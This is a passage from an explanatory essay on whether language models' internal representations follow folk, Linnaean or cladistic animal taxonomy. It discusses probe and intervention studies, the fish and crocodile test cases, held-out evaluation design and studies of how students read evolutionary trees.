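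3. Run the map backwards. For a parent o, calculate W†(o − b), where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its 160 strongest dimensions. The result is roughly where a child of that parent should lie at layer 12.
4. Average the results for all examples with the same parent, and scale the average to length 1. This gives one direction v for each category.

Sakata and colleagues learn a separate map for each level of the tree, with one from animals to orders and another from orders to broad groups.

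To read the parent of a new child with representation a, they calculate v · a for each candidate category's direction v and choose the category with the highest score. Suppose representations had only two numbers, the mammal direction was (0.6, 0.8), the fish direction was (0.8, 0.6), and the child was at (2, 1). The mammal score would be 2.0 and the fish score 2.2, so the readout would be "fish". Accuracy depends only on which category scores highest, so this narrow miss would count the same as a miss with a very low mammal score.

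An ordinary probe can predict a category only after training on children of that category. The backwards map can be tested on held-out branches because it produces a direction from the representation of the category's name. Sakata and colleagues compared the map with a linear classifier, which they had to train on some of the test data, and with a simple average of each category's children. On organisms, Llama 3.1 8B's readout was right 72% of the time with the map, 55% with the classifier and 44% with the average.

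The causal test, the one that replaced France with Germany for "Paris", uses the same directions. At every layer, Sakata and colleagues change the representation of the child's last token:

new h = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here v_old is the direction of the true parent, v_new is the direction of a substitute, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the strength of the change. The substitute only has to rank above the true parent and need not be the model's top answer.

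The table gives organism scores for two kinds of prompt, the multiple-choice question and a plain sentence ending in "is a". The multiple-choice scores cover only the items that all four models answered correctly.

| Model | Readout, multiple choice | Intervention, multiple choice | Readout, plain sentence | Intervention, plain sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% | 81% | 72% |
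| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% | 79% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% | 80% | 47% |

All four models' representations contain a good deal of information about the Linnaean hierarchy, but how much the directions affect the answers depends heavily on the prompt. For Qwen3 14B, the success rate rose from 12% to 47% when the prompt was the plain sentence. With that prompt, the simple average of a category's children did slightly better than the learned map, at 54%.

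Some of the readout's accuracy may have little to do with biology. Sakata and colleagues also learned maps from other hierarchies, such as places, people and organisations, and applied maps learned on one subject to another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but interventions became much less effective, and almost never worked for some pairs of subjects. A good readout score for animals is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on a biological classification when it answers.

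### The dolphin that came out as a fish

In one of a few examples that Sakata and colleagues print, a readout of Llama 3.1 8B placed the dolphin under cetaceans and then under fish. This looks like the conflict between folk and scientific classification appearing inside a model, with the scientific answer at one level and the folk answer at the next.

But the representation that the second step classified as a fish was probably the one for "Cetacea", not "dolphin", because the map from orders to broad groups takes an order as its child. Sakata and colleagues do not say this about the dolphin example. However, *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Japanese version of the study that used Llama 3 8B, lists a failure in which the child is "Cetacea", the correct parent is "Mammal" and the prediction is "Fish". The two examples are almost certainly of the same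 kind.

The example is much less relevant to folk taxonomy because "Cetacea" is a technical term that few people use outside biology, so people rarely discuss whether Cetacea are fish in everyday speech. The error might still come from the words that appear near "Cetacea", since texts about Cetacea are mostly about the sea. But it does not show that the model represents the ordinary word "dolphin" as a kind of fish.

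It is also unclear whether the model itself would have given the wrong answer. According to the appendix, Sakata and colleagues kept a child-parent pair only when the model chose the right parent in the multiple-choice test. If "Cetacea" and "Mammal" passed, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer and only the readout was wrong. Sakata and colleagues do not confirm that this pair passed, and only 48 of the 87 orders remained for this model after filtering. The pair could have passed despite the failed readout, because the readout uses layer 12 of 32 and the model could still arrive at "mammal" in later layers.

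The only other organism they show a result for is the panther, which the readout correctly places among the carnivores and then the mammals. They list no results for bats, seals, penguins or crocodiles, so we can't tell whether the readout failed more often on animals whose folk and evolutionary classifications conflict than on other animals.

A single error would be weak evidence that the model represents dolphins as fishlike, even if the error concerned the word "dolphin". About 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's organism readouts were wrong in the main test. There are six broad groups, so if top-level errors were spread evenly over the five wrong ones, one in five of those errors about a mammal would be "fish" by chance. If a fishlike representation instead made every error about dolphins come out as "fish", one such error would favour that representation by at most five to one. The real ratio is lower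 because Sakata and colleagues chose which errors to print, and a dolphin classified as a fish is a better illustration than most.

A fuller test would be fairly easy to run, since Sakata and colleagues have released their code. Researchers could learn a map directly from animals to broad groups, skipping the orders, and compare the fish and mammal scores of dolphins, seals and manatees with those of land mammals such as cows and rats. If the sea mammals had consistently higher fish scores, that would be good evidence that the representations reflect resemblance or habitat as well as descent. Adding otters and hippos, which spend much of their time in water but do not look like fish, would help separate the effect of resemblance from that of habitat.

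### What a whale test cannot decide

Even complete results for whales could not distinguish a model that uses Linnaean classification from one that uses cladistic classification, because both schemes group dolphins with cows. The answer "mammal" also would not show that a model prefers science to everyday speech, because people now call whales mammals in everyday speech too, although Dupré remarks that children reliably have to be taught this.

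Whales are more useful for questions about smaller groups. DNA evidence places them inside the even-toed hoofed mammals, closer to cows than pigs are. Given a cow, a pig and a dolphin, cladistics therefore pairs the cow with the dolphin, while folk and older Linnaean classification pair it with the pig. Sakata and colleagues used an answer key that lists Cetacea and Artiodactyla, the traditional order of even-toed hoofed mammals, as separate orders. A readout that placed the dolphin in Artiodactyla would count as an error, even though cladistics supports that placement.

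Dupré's point about the word "whale" suggests the sperm whale, the blue whale and the dolphin as another set. Everyday speech pairs the two whales, while both scientific schemes pair the sperm whale with the dolphin, because these two animals have teeth and belong to the same branch. But the two whales' names share a word, which could lead a model to pair them regardless of what it represents about the animals.

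Strict cladistics also raises a problem with the question "Fish or mammal?", which assumes that an animal cannot be both. The biologist Bret Weinstein, in an exchange with Andrew Brower, argues that names should follow clades even when the results are surprising, and that schoolchildren should learn that they, like whales and bats, are fish.

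## Fish: an everyday group that is not a branch of the tree

Weinstein's view that schoolchildren are fish follows from the shape of the family tree, because any clade that contains every fish also contains people. Evolutionary biology has no group that matches the everyday word. Finding "fish" in a language model's representations with a probe still wouldn't show that the model encodes a folk category, because a model that stored only clades would pass the same test.

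### Why no clade matches "fish"

The everyday group "fish" includes salmon and lungfish but not cows. The closest living relatives of lungfish are the tetrapods, the clade of four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants that lost limbs, such as snakes and whales. Cows are tetrapods, so any clade that contains both salmon and lungfish also contains cows.

The evidence for this placement is strong. *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* compares 697 matching genes from 10 vertebrates and, separately, 96,601 positions in DNA that does not code for proteins. Both comparisons give the same tree, on which lungfish and tetrapods last shared an ancestor about 420 million years ago. An earlier analysis, *43 genes support the lungfish-coelacanth grouping*, instead groups lungfish with coelacanths, which are deep-sea fish, and finds that the pair are the closest relatives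 of tetrapods. On both trees, lungfish are more closely related to tetrapods than to salmon, so "fish" is not a branch of either.

About 96% of fish species are ray-finned fish, which form a clade. The others are sharks, rays, the jawless lampreys and hagfish, and the lungfish and coelacanths, which have only six and two surviving species respectively, according to *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates*. A probe trained on trout, tuna and cod might therefore detect only ray-finned fish and still classify nearly every fish species correctly. Testing it on sharks would show whether it also detects other fish.

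Biologists still call lungfish fish. *A detailed 3D MRI brain atlas of the African lungfish Protopterus annectens* describes them as bony fish that are closer to amphibians than to other fishes.

### How one benchmark assembled "fish"

Anyone who builds a test from a scientific database has to deal with this. Bio-VQA, the image benchmark in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, has 10,000 pictures from each of ten groups of organisms. One class name was enough to collect the birds. Fish took six:

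- Actinopterygii, the ray-finned fish
- Teleostei, a large group within the ray-finned fish that includes salmon
- Elasmobranchii, the sharks and rays
- Holocephali, the chimaeras
- Coelacanthi, the coelacanths
- Dipneusti, the lungfish

The first two classes overlap because the GBIF database puts some ray-finned fish in one and some in the other. The list has no lampreys or hagfish, so "fish" in Bio-VQA means jawed vertebrates that are not tetrapods.

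The benchmark gives partial credit for near misses, but its answer key has no rank between phylum and class. The credit for a wrong species is

2 × depth of the lowest shared group / (depth of answer + depth of truth)

where a phylum has depth 1 and a species depth 6. A model that calls a lungfish a salmon shares only the phylum with the right answer and gets 2 × 1 / (6 + 6), or 0.17. A model that calls it a mouse also gets 0.17. The first error follows folk taxonomy and the second would be closer on the evolutionary tree, but the score treats them alike.

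In Bio-VQA, models got 27% of fish answers exactly right, compared with 55% for birds. Only mosses and their relatives were harder. The difficulty seems to lie mostly in recognising the animal from a picture. Models do far better when given a species name in text, and in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* they classified 94.9% of fishes correctly. The awkward definition of the group is probably not the main reason for the low Bio-VQA score, because accepting synonyms raised it by only 0.3 points.

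### How to read "fish" from a model that stores only clades

Published work does not appear to contain the argument that follows, so it is only as good as its premises.

1. Suppose a model stores which clades an animal belongs to, and nothing about folk categories.
2. Vertebrates and tetrapods are among those clades, and each has its own direction in the model's representations.
3. Every tetrapod is a vertebrate.
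4. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can subtract one stored property from another.

It follows that a probe can read "fish" as vertebrate minus tetrapod:

| Animal | Vertebrate | Tetrapod | Vertebrate − tetrapod |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| lungfish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| crab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a constant of −0.5, every fish scores 0.5 and everything else scores −0.5. The probe therefore separates fish from other animals perfectly, although the model has no fish category. The same method can recover the older usage that counted whales as fish. Adding the whale clade back gives the dolphin 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 before the constant and leaves the cow at 0.

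The second premise is the most likely to fail. The two directions have to be distinct, though not necessarily at right angles, and a model might encode clades in a way that a weighted sum cannot read. That would make "fish" harder to find in a clade-only model. Such an encoding seems unlikely for groups this large, because researchers have read the Linnaean hierarchy well from several models with linear methods.

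So a successful probe for "fish" does not show that a model stores a folk category. This applies to some well-known results. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses mammal, bird, reptile and fish as its example of a set of categories, and finds that most of its 593 noun categories from WordNet have a vector that separates members from other words. We would expect a good vector for "fish" whether a model had folk categories or clades.

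The probe's direction also does not reveal what the model stores. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that reads a property can be almost at right angles to the direction that represents it, unless the lengths of both vectors are limited.

An intervention could test this better. If "vertebrate" is the first axis and "tetrapod" is the second, salmon is at (1, 0) and the fish direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction moves salmon to (0.5, 0.5), which halves its vertebrate value and raises its tetrapod value from 0 to 0.5. Answers about whether salmon have backbones or legs should then get worse. If "fish" had a separate direction, removing it would not affect those answers. A probe may find a blend of the two directions, so worse answers would be suggestive but not conclusive.

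A language model may still store fish as a folk category, though a probe can't confirm it. In Zaslavsky and colleagues' model of efficient naming, fish were the first animals to get a word of their own, and a language model could easily have a fish feature for similar reasons.

### What a model with only folk classes cannot do

Now suppose that a model stores only each animal's everyday class: fish, reptile, bird or mammal. Salmon and lungfish then have identical representations, so any probe, linear or not, must give them the same score. A probe can still recover the tetrapods by combining reptiles, birds and mammals (and amphibians, if the list includes them). It cannot recover the clade of lungfish and tetrapods, because that would require separating lungfish from salmon.

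The tree of eight animals (shark, salmon, lungfish, lizard, crocodile, pigeon, cow and dolphin) has seven clades. If the dolphin counts as a mammal, as it does in modern speech, the clades divide as follows.

| Clade | Everyday class that it splits | Readable from everyday classes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all eight | none | yes |
| all but the shark | fish | no |
| lungfish and the five tetrapods | fish | no |
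| the five tetrapods | none | yes |
| lizard, crocodile, pigeon | none | yes |
| crocodile, pigeon | reptile | no |
| cow, dolphin | none | yes |

Only the three clades that split an everyday class distinguish the two kinds of model. Finding "mammal", "tetrapod" or "fish" in a model does not, because either kind would produce all three.

Even for those three clades, only one of the two possible results is informative. For example, a probe trained to separate tetrapods from ray-finned fish could be applied to the lungfish. If the probe groups the lungfish with the tetrapods, folk classes alone cannot explain the result. If it groups the lungfish with the ray-finned fish, the model may have only folk classes, or the probe may have found the tetrapod clade, which correctly excludes the lungfish.

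### The objection from species-level detail

Real models store far more than a handful of classes. They represent each animal's name separately, so a probe can add "lungfish" to the tetrapods itself. A model with detailed folk categories and no knowledge of descent would then appear to contain the clade. With enough detail, a probe can build any grouping from any model's representations, so it can no longer distinguish the two models.

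This objection is correct about the probe's training animals, and adding more does not help much. According to *Bony fish genomes*, biologists recognise 514 families of bony fish. Each representation in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 2,048 numbers, so even with one animal from every family, a linear probe could almost certainly fit any labels.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a related criticism of Park and colleagues, who had also found that the vectors for nested categories form right angles. The paper reports that the same method gives much the same angles for five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated objects, and for real animal categories in a model with random, untrained word vectors. These results are a good reason not to treat right angles as evidence of a stored taxonomy. They are a weaker objection to the finding that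 the vectors pick out words left out of training, since a nonsense category gives a probe nothing to generalise from.

The important test is therefore whether a probe works on animals outside its training data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that 591 of its neural-network probes fitted their training items almost perfectly, but 426 of them (72%) collapsed on new items.

### Holding out whole families

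Randomly splitting animals into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because close relatives such as salmon and trout can end up in different sets. Ecologists have the same problem when they predict where a species can live. *Relating Habitat Suitability and Survival Rates in a Phylogenetic Framework* explains that randomly chosen test sites tend to be near training sites, which makes a model look more reliable than it is, and compares random selection with leaving out whole geographic blocks.

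Park and colleagues used an even easier split. They added plurals and capitalised forms to each category, then randomly put 70% of the words in training and 30% in the test. If "shark", "Shark", "sharks" and "Sharks" count as separate words, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that a test word from this set has at least one of its other three forms in training. Their control, which shuffled the vectors among words, does not address this overlap, because shuffling also breaks the link between "shark" and "sharks".

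For fish, the natural block is the biological family, so salmon, trout and char would all go into training or all into the test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly left entire types of scenario out of a probe's training, using short stories about people, so that the probe could not rely on familiar settings.

The probe's score on held-out families should be compared with the scores of probes trained on random groups. Suppose 20 of 60 animal families are fish. Researchers could pick 20 of the 60 at random, label them "fish", train and test a probe in the same way, and repeat this 999 times. The real fish would beat every random group by luck only 1 time in 1,000. Researchers could also run the random groups with salmon in training and trout in the test. The probes' success in this test would measure how much they gain from having seen close relatives.

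Passing this test would show that the representations contain something general about fish, but not what it is. The category "vertebrates that are not tetrapods" generalises to new families just as well as a folk category does, and "lives in water" would probably also do better than the random groups.

The lungfish is harder to test because it is one word, and one success could easily be luck. We can address this by ranking fish families by how close they come to the tetrapods. Suppose there are 50 families, including one of lungfish and one of coelacanths. We train a probe to separate tetrapods from ray-finned fish, leaving out the lungfish and the coelacanth, and score each ray-finned family with a probe trained without it. If the probe's direction has nothing to do with kinship, the lungfish should rank first about 1 time in 50, and the lungfish and the coelacanth should take the top two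 places about 1 time in 1,225.

That calculation assumes the lungfish has no other reason to score high, but it breathes air, and people who write about it often mention the move onto land. Mudskippers would make a good check because they are ray-finned fish that spend much of their time out of water. If they also rank near the top, the probe is probably detecting life on land.

### Jellyfish, starfish and catfish

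Many fish have "fish" in their names. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* notes that an English compound noun usually names a subset of whatever its last noun names, so a catfish is a kind of fish, not a kind of cat. Jellyfish, starfish, crayfish and silverfish are exceptions. A probe could do fairly well by detecting the letters "fish" instead of any biological information. On a list of 40 fish, 12 of them with "fish" in their names, and 40 other animals without it, this method would classify 65% correctly.

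Holding out families does not solve this, because catfish and swordfish belong to different families. *RankAlign* (2025) used a stricter split of "is a kind of" pairs, in which training and test shared no words or categories, leaving 419 test pairs instead of 1,000. That does not solve it either, because "catfish" and "swordfish" are different words, so one could still be in the training set and the other in the test set.

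How much models rely on such names is unclear. No published study appears to have tested it on jellyfish and starfish, and the indirect evidence is mixed:

- *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that similarity scores for compounds, in embeddings from Google and OpenAI, correlated more strongly with ratings of the last noun's contribution than with ratings of the first noun's. This suggests that "fish" would matter more than "jelly". But compounds with an unrelated meaning, such as "bluetooth", did not resemble the sum of their parts.
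- *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that when Llama 2 7B reads a word made of several tokens, information about the last token's identity fades in the early layers. If a model splits "jellyfish" into "jelly" and "fish", a probe on an early layer may simply be reading the token "fish".
- *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that word length, another surface property, survived in the combined representation in some models and not in others. Later layers are therefore safer, but not safe.
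- *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) describes a model, tuned to supply broader terms, that was often swayed by shared wording. For "extant", defined as "still in existence", it gave "existent" when the right answer was "real".

The simplest control is to balance the test set:

| | Fish | Not fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name ends in "fish" | catfish, swordfish, goldfish | jellyfish, crayfish, silverfish |
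| Name does not | salmon, tuna, cod | squid, crab, beetle |

With equal numbers in each cell, the spelling rule does no better than chance. A probe might classify the jellyfish as a fish because it lives in the sea, so the silverfish and the beetle are useful because they live on land.

Researchers could also train a classifier on the spelling of the names alone and measure how much more accurate the probe is. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires this kind of comparison, made against the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences.

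Animals with two names, such as "starfish" and "sea star" or "crayfish" and "crawdad", allow a more direct measurement of the name's effect. If "starfish" gets a higher fish score than "sea star" in the same sentence, the animal cannot be the reason. The name probably is, although people may also use the two words in different kinds of text.

The lungfish has the same problem as the catfish. The word "fish" in its name leads a model to associate it with fish, so the model could represent its kinship with tetrapods and still seem to follow folk taxonomy. The coelacanth is a better choice because its English name does not suggest a fish, and it is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon on both of the competing trees.

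## Birds and reptiles: where the two scientific classifications disagree

The crocodile is a better test case than the dolphin or the lungfish for distinguishing Linnaean from cladistic classification. Both classifications group the dolphin with the cow, and the word "fish" in the lungfish's name could affect where a language model places it. The crocodile's name does not indicate its relatives, and only cladistics puts it closer to a pigeon than to a lizard. If a model's representations also put it closer to the pigeon, everyday speech and the older school biology could not easily explain the result.

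### Why a crocodile is closer kin to a pigeon

Crocodiles and birds are archosaurs, a clade that also includes the extinct dinosaurs and pterosaurs. Lizards, snakes and the lizard-like tuatara form a separate clade, the lepidosaurs. *Dinosaurs*, a review of the chromosomes of reptiles and birds, dates the archosaurs to about 250 million years ago and the split between crocodiles and birds to 210–250 million years ago. The line leading to lizards had branched off earlier. Birds arose about 150 million years ago from theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes *Tyrannosaurus*, so under cladistics a pigeon is both a reptile and a dinosaur.

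Anatomy and DNA both support grouping crocodilians with birds. Vanderbilt University's *Tree Thinking* lists the gizzard, a muscular stomach that grinds food, as a feature that crocodilians and birds inherited from their shared ancestor. *Gekko japonicus genome reveals evolution of adhesive toe pads and tail regeneration* presents a tree built from the whole genomes of 16 vertebrates, which also groups the two together.

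Dolphins look like fish because they evolved that shape separately. Crocodiles look like lizards because both kept an ancestral form, as Blacquiere and Hoese (2016) explain in *A valid assessment of students' skill in determining relationships on evolutionary trees*. The ancestors of birds also had this form, but birds lost it, so the resemblance is not evidence that crocodiles and lizards are each other's closest relatives.

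The crocodile is a hard case for a model that learns by predicting text. Classifying a dolphin as a mammal helps predict much of what is written about it, but classifying a crocodile as an archosaur, the group that also includes birds, is less useful. It predicts a gizzard and a four-chambered heart, while most writing about crocodiles concerns scales, teeth, basking and cold blood, and much of that is true of lizards and false of pigeons. A model could encode the family tree accurately and still predict text better by representing crocodiles as similar to lizards.

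Folk and Linnaean classification both put birds in a category of their own because birds are so distinctive. According to *Human Attitude toward Reptiles*, people almost always do this, in both traditional science and folk naming. Schoolbooks probably reinforce the habit. *Walking and talking the tree of life* reports that textbooks in US high schools and large universities present classification by ranks. But it counts a book as doing so if it names any rank above genus, and such a book could still explain that birds descend from dinosaurs.

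### The crocodile, lizard and pigeon test

The simplest version of the test takes the representations of the three words at one layer and asks which two lie closest together.

| Classification | Closest pair | The third animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folk, by appearance | crocodile and lizard | pigeon, far from both |
| Older Linnaean | crocodile and lizard | pigeon, equally far from both |
| Cladistic, by time since a common ancestor | crocodile and pigeon | lizard, equally far from both |

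Comparing the distances directly can give the wrong answer, because some words are close to almost every other word. Suppose "pigeon" is 0.10 nearer to every other animal than it should be, perhaps because it is a common word. "Crocodile" might then be 0.45 from "pigeon" and 0.50 from "lizard", and the model would appear to follow cladistics.

Adding a fourth animal from outside the group solves this. Four animals can form two pairs in three ways, and the tree that fits best is the one whose two pairs have the smallest total distance. With invented distances for a cow:

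| Pairs | Total distance |
| --- | --- |
| crocodile–lizard and pigeon–cow | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 |
| crocodile–pigeon and lizard–cow | 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15 |
| crocodile–cow and lizard–pigeon | 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20 |

The pigeon appears once in every row, so its 0.10 lowers all three totals equally and doesn't change their order. The smallest total is for the grouping of the crocodile with the lizard after all. The cow has its own associations because it is warm-blooded like the pigeon, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with a frog and a salmon.

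Even then, the result means little until researchers have ruled out other reasons for two words to be close. They can control for habitat fairly easily by comparing a crocodile with a heron and a water monitor, a large lizard that swims well. It is harder to control for how often the names appear together, which can bias the result in either direction. Articles about zoos mention crocodiles with lizards, while popular science repeats that birds are the crocodile's closest living relatives. A model could learn that one statement and place "crocodile" closer to "bird" without encoding anything else about the evolutionary tree. Researchers could count how often the names in each pair appear together in a large body of text and choose pairs with similar counts, such as a gharial (a slender-snouted crocodilian) with a puffin and with a skink.

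No living bird is shaped like a crocodile, so body shape cannot be matched. Other sets of three animals can help, because in them resemblance suggests a different grouping.

| Three animals | Pair by resemblance | Older scientific pair | Cladistic pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyrannosaurus, pterodactyl, pigeon | pterodactyl and pigeon (both fly) | Tyrannosaurus and pterodactyl | Tyrannosaurus and pigeon |
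| anole, gecko, python | anole and gecko (both small lizards) | gecko and python | anole and python |
| lizard, frog, cow | lizard and frog | none, three classes | lizard and cow |

The anole set comes from the gecko genome study, in which the anole's DNA is closer to the python's than to the gecko's, although an older grouping put the python with the gecko. The top two sets are unusual because all three approaches give different answers. Their drawbacks are that people often call pterodactyls dinosaurs and that "python" is also a programming language, so "cobra" would be a better choice.

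Four crocodilian names, 20 lizards and 20 birds would give 1,600 triplets, but the crocodile test would be weaker than that number might suggest, because all the triplets depend on where the model places four closely related words. As with the lungfish, only one of the two results would be informative. If crocodiles are closer to birds than to lizards after this matching, that is good evidence that the model encodes descent.

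### Comparing all of a model's distances with two trees

A broader approach uses every pair of animals and correlates the distance between their representations with their distance on a reference tree. The tree distance can be a count of ranks, such as 1 for the same family and 2 for the same order, or the length of the branches connecting the two species, measured in years or mutations.

The pairs of animals are not independent, so the usual significance tests do not apply. The standard alternative, a Mantel test, shuffles the animals' names on one set of distances and recalculates the correlation, perhaps 999 times, to see how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the original. This can show that a model's distances follow a tree, but not which of two similar trees they follow.

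Rank distances and branch lengths are strongly correlated. In *Beyond Family Labels*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed a measure of kinship for a system that reconstructs the 3D shapes of birds from photographs. The correlation was 0.85 across the 136 pairs of their 17 species. Some of that agreement is built in, because they used a genetic tree to help set the rank distances between orders.

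If a model's distances follow ranks alone, with some noise, and correlate with them at 0.60, they should also correlate with branch lengths at about 0.60 × 0.85, or 0.51. The only evidence for ranks over descent would be a difference of 0.09, which could easily be noise with only 17 species. Wilson and Kemp's bird names raise a similar problem because their two checklists overlap so much.

Adding reptiles creates a real but small disagreement between the trees. A set of 20 birds, 20 lizards and snakes, 20 mammals and 4 crocodilians has 2,016 pairs, and only 160 of them (8%) join a crocodilian to a bird or to a lizard or snake. The expected difference in distance is also small. If crocodiles split from birds 230 million years ago and from lizards 280 million years ago, they are only 18% closer to birds. Measuring distance in mutations instead of years could even reverse the order, since a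 fast-evolving bird can differ more from a crocodile than a slow-evolving lizard does. It therefore seems better to report the crocodilian pairs separately than to rely on one overall correlation.

Researchers have used these methods on human languages, which also have family trees. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares the distances between languages inside NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, with how different the languages' words sound. The correlation was 0.65 for closely related languages, 0.10 between branches of Indo-European, and 0.04 for unrelated families. The last figure is hard to interpret because nearly all unrelated languages score close to the maximum difference in sound, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. Distances based on taxonomic rank have the same limitation, because every pair of vertebrates from different classes gets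 the same number.

The overall correlation also nearly doubled, to 0.24, when the researchers removed an English sentence that had surrounded every word. An animal test that places all its names in the same sentence might similarly understate the structure.

Another option is to build a tree from the model's own distances and look at its branches. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) does this for a different translation model using neighbour-joining, which repeatedly links the two items that best fit together as neighbours. Indo-European languages formed a single branch, and distances along the tree correlated with the model's original distances at 0.988. This correlation measures how treelike the model's distances are, not whether the tree is historically correct, so a model that sorted animals by folk category could score just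 as well. For animals, the test would be whether the method joins crocodiles to birds before it joins either to lizards.

### A model trained on DNA

The clearest evidence that a model can encode evolutionary descent comes from Goodfire's study of the DNA model Evo 2. The study's reference tree covered more than 2,400 species of bacteria, with branch lengths that reflect mutations in 120 genes.

Goodfire took random stretches of 4,000 DNA letters, covering about 5% of each genome, and averaged the model's representations from layer 24 of 32 over the second half of each stretch to get one vector per species. It didn't use the same gene from each species because close relatives have similar genes, which would have produced similar representations regardless of what the model had learned.

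Distances between these vectors mostly grew with evolutionary distance. The match was closest when Goodfire measured along a curved surface, by linking each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and adding up the steps on the shortest route between two species. The relationship was roughly linear except at the largest distances, which nearly all involved one order of bacteria that lack cell walls.

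Goodfire then searched for a flat version of the same map by learning a projection of the vectors onto 10 dimensions. Distances between the projected vectors correlated with distances in the tree at 0.98. When Goodfire left about 20 whole clades out of training, the correlation for those clades was about 0.9, so the projection had learned something general about kinship but had also overfit somewhat.

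We should not expect the same from a language model. Species inherit their DNA, so its statistics reflect descent whether or not anyone has studied the species. Goodfire could predict positions in the 10-dimensional map, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often short combinations of up to four DNA letters occur in a genome. A language model learns instead from how people write about animals, which depends on what they see and what they were taught. A sentence about a crocodile basking on a riverbank contains no evidence of its kinship with pigeons. Bacteria also have no everyday names that would pull the DNA model towards a rival grouping.

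The same method should work on language models, even if the result differs. Researchers could learn a projection from a model's representations of fish, amphibians, mammals, lizards and snakes, leaving out all archosaurs, and then check where crocodiles and birds fall.

### How students read a tree that contradicts the names

People do not always follow a correct evolutionary tree, even when it is in front of them. In *When Relationships Depicted Diagrammatically Conflict With Prior Knowledge*, Novick and Catley (2014) gave college students and 10th graders pairs of evolutionary trees with identical branches. One tree in each pair showed unfamiliar organisms, and the other showed familiar ones whose true relationships contradict common beliefs, such as mushrooms being closer to animals than to plants. Both groups read the unfamiliar trees more accurately.

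In another experiment by the same researchers, about half the college students refused to count birds as reptiles even when the tree clearly marked the evidence, according to Vanderbilt University. These students also excluded crocodiles. Their answer was wrong by the usual definition of "reptile", but it fit the tree because it kept crocodiles and birds together.

Blacquiere and Hoese found that appearance interfered less. They gave 205 biology students 18 questions, each with an evolutionary tree and a choice between two possible closest relatives.

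| What the wrong answer had in its favour | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| It looked more like the animal in question | 71% |
| Nothing | 69% |
| It was nearer along the tips of the tree | 60% |
| Fewer forks separated it from the animal | 57% |
| All three | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. Misleading features of the drawing lowered accuracy, but a look-alike did not measurably lower it. This is weaker evidence than Novick and Catley's because the questions used different animals and trees, whereas they kept the branches the same. Resemblance did mislead some students. When an interview question asked whether a sparrow or a lizard was the crocodile's closest relative, two of the students quoted chose the lizard because of how it looks.

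Students can also show how they group animals without naming the groups. Novick, Catley and Funk (2011), *Inference Is Bliss*, told students that two animals use different enzymes and asked which enzyme a third animal uses. In an example from Novick (2009), *Hamsters and Parrots and Snakes Oh My*, a garter snake has one enzyme, a badger has the other, and students are asked which one a robin has. The effect of showing students an evolutionary tree depended on how much biology they had studied.

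### Asking language models about birds and reptiles

*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* reports August 2025 tests of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 21,955 species of animals, plants and fungi. For each species, the models answered multiple-choice questions about its groups, from kingdom down to family. Accuracy averaged between 93.9% and 97.1% for every vertebrate class. Across all species, it averaged 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when they were close relatives of the right answer.

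These scores provide almost no evidence about cladistic knowledge. The answer key uses Linnaean labels, so treating birds as a branch of the reptiles would not raise a model's score and might lower it. The prompt also instructed each model to act as an expert in taxonomy, which encourages the official answer. Birds had the lowest score of any vertebrate class, but the study does not report whether the wrong answers were reptile groups, and its logs are not public.

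"Is a pigeon a reptile?" is a poor test by itself because "no" is correct in everyday English and "yes" is correct in cladistics, so the answer may only show how the model interpreted "reptile". Asking the question once with "in everyday speech" and once with "in cladistic classification" would show whether the model can give both answers. The same applies to "Is a pigeon a dinosaur?", although popular writing has made "yes" a familiar answer.

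Questions about kinship avoid the ambiguity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Tree Thinking Answers* asks whether a crocodile is more closely related to a lizard or to a bird, equally related to both, or related to the lizard but not to the bird. The correct answer is the bird. The exercise and its solution are online, so models may have memorised them, and it would be better to use a caiman, a skink and a puffin instead.

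The answers from Novick and Catley's students suggest also asking a model about crocodiles and birds separately. Classifying both as reptiles follows cladistics, while classifying only crocodiles as reptiles follows folk or Linnaean usage. If the model classifies neither as reptiles, its answers match those of the students who kept crocodiles and birds together.

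## When resemblance and kinship disagree in a model's inferences

Novick's question about which enzyme a robin has is an example of property induction, which means extending a new fact about one category to another. Researchers can ask language models similar questions, and the answers don't depend on how a model interprets a word like "reptile".

Familiar properties make poor tests because a model may have read that trout and tuna both have gills, and can then answer from memory without grouping the two fish. Nobody has written about which animals are "daxable", so a model that extends this invented property from trout to tuna but not to cows must be relying on something else it has learned about them. Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, explained people's answers by assuming that they expect an unknown property to follow the same pattern as properties they know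 better. If models do the same, an invented property should show which animals they treat as having the most in common.

### How people extend a new property

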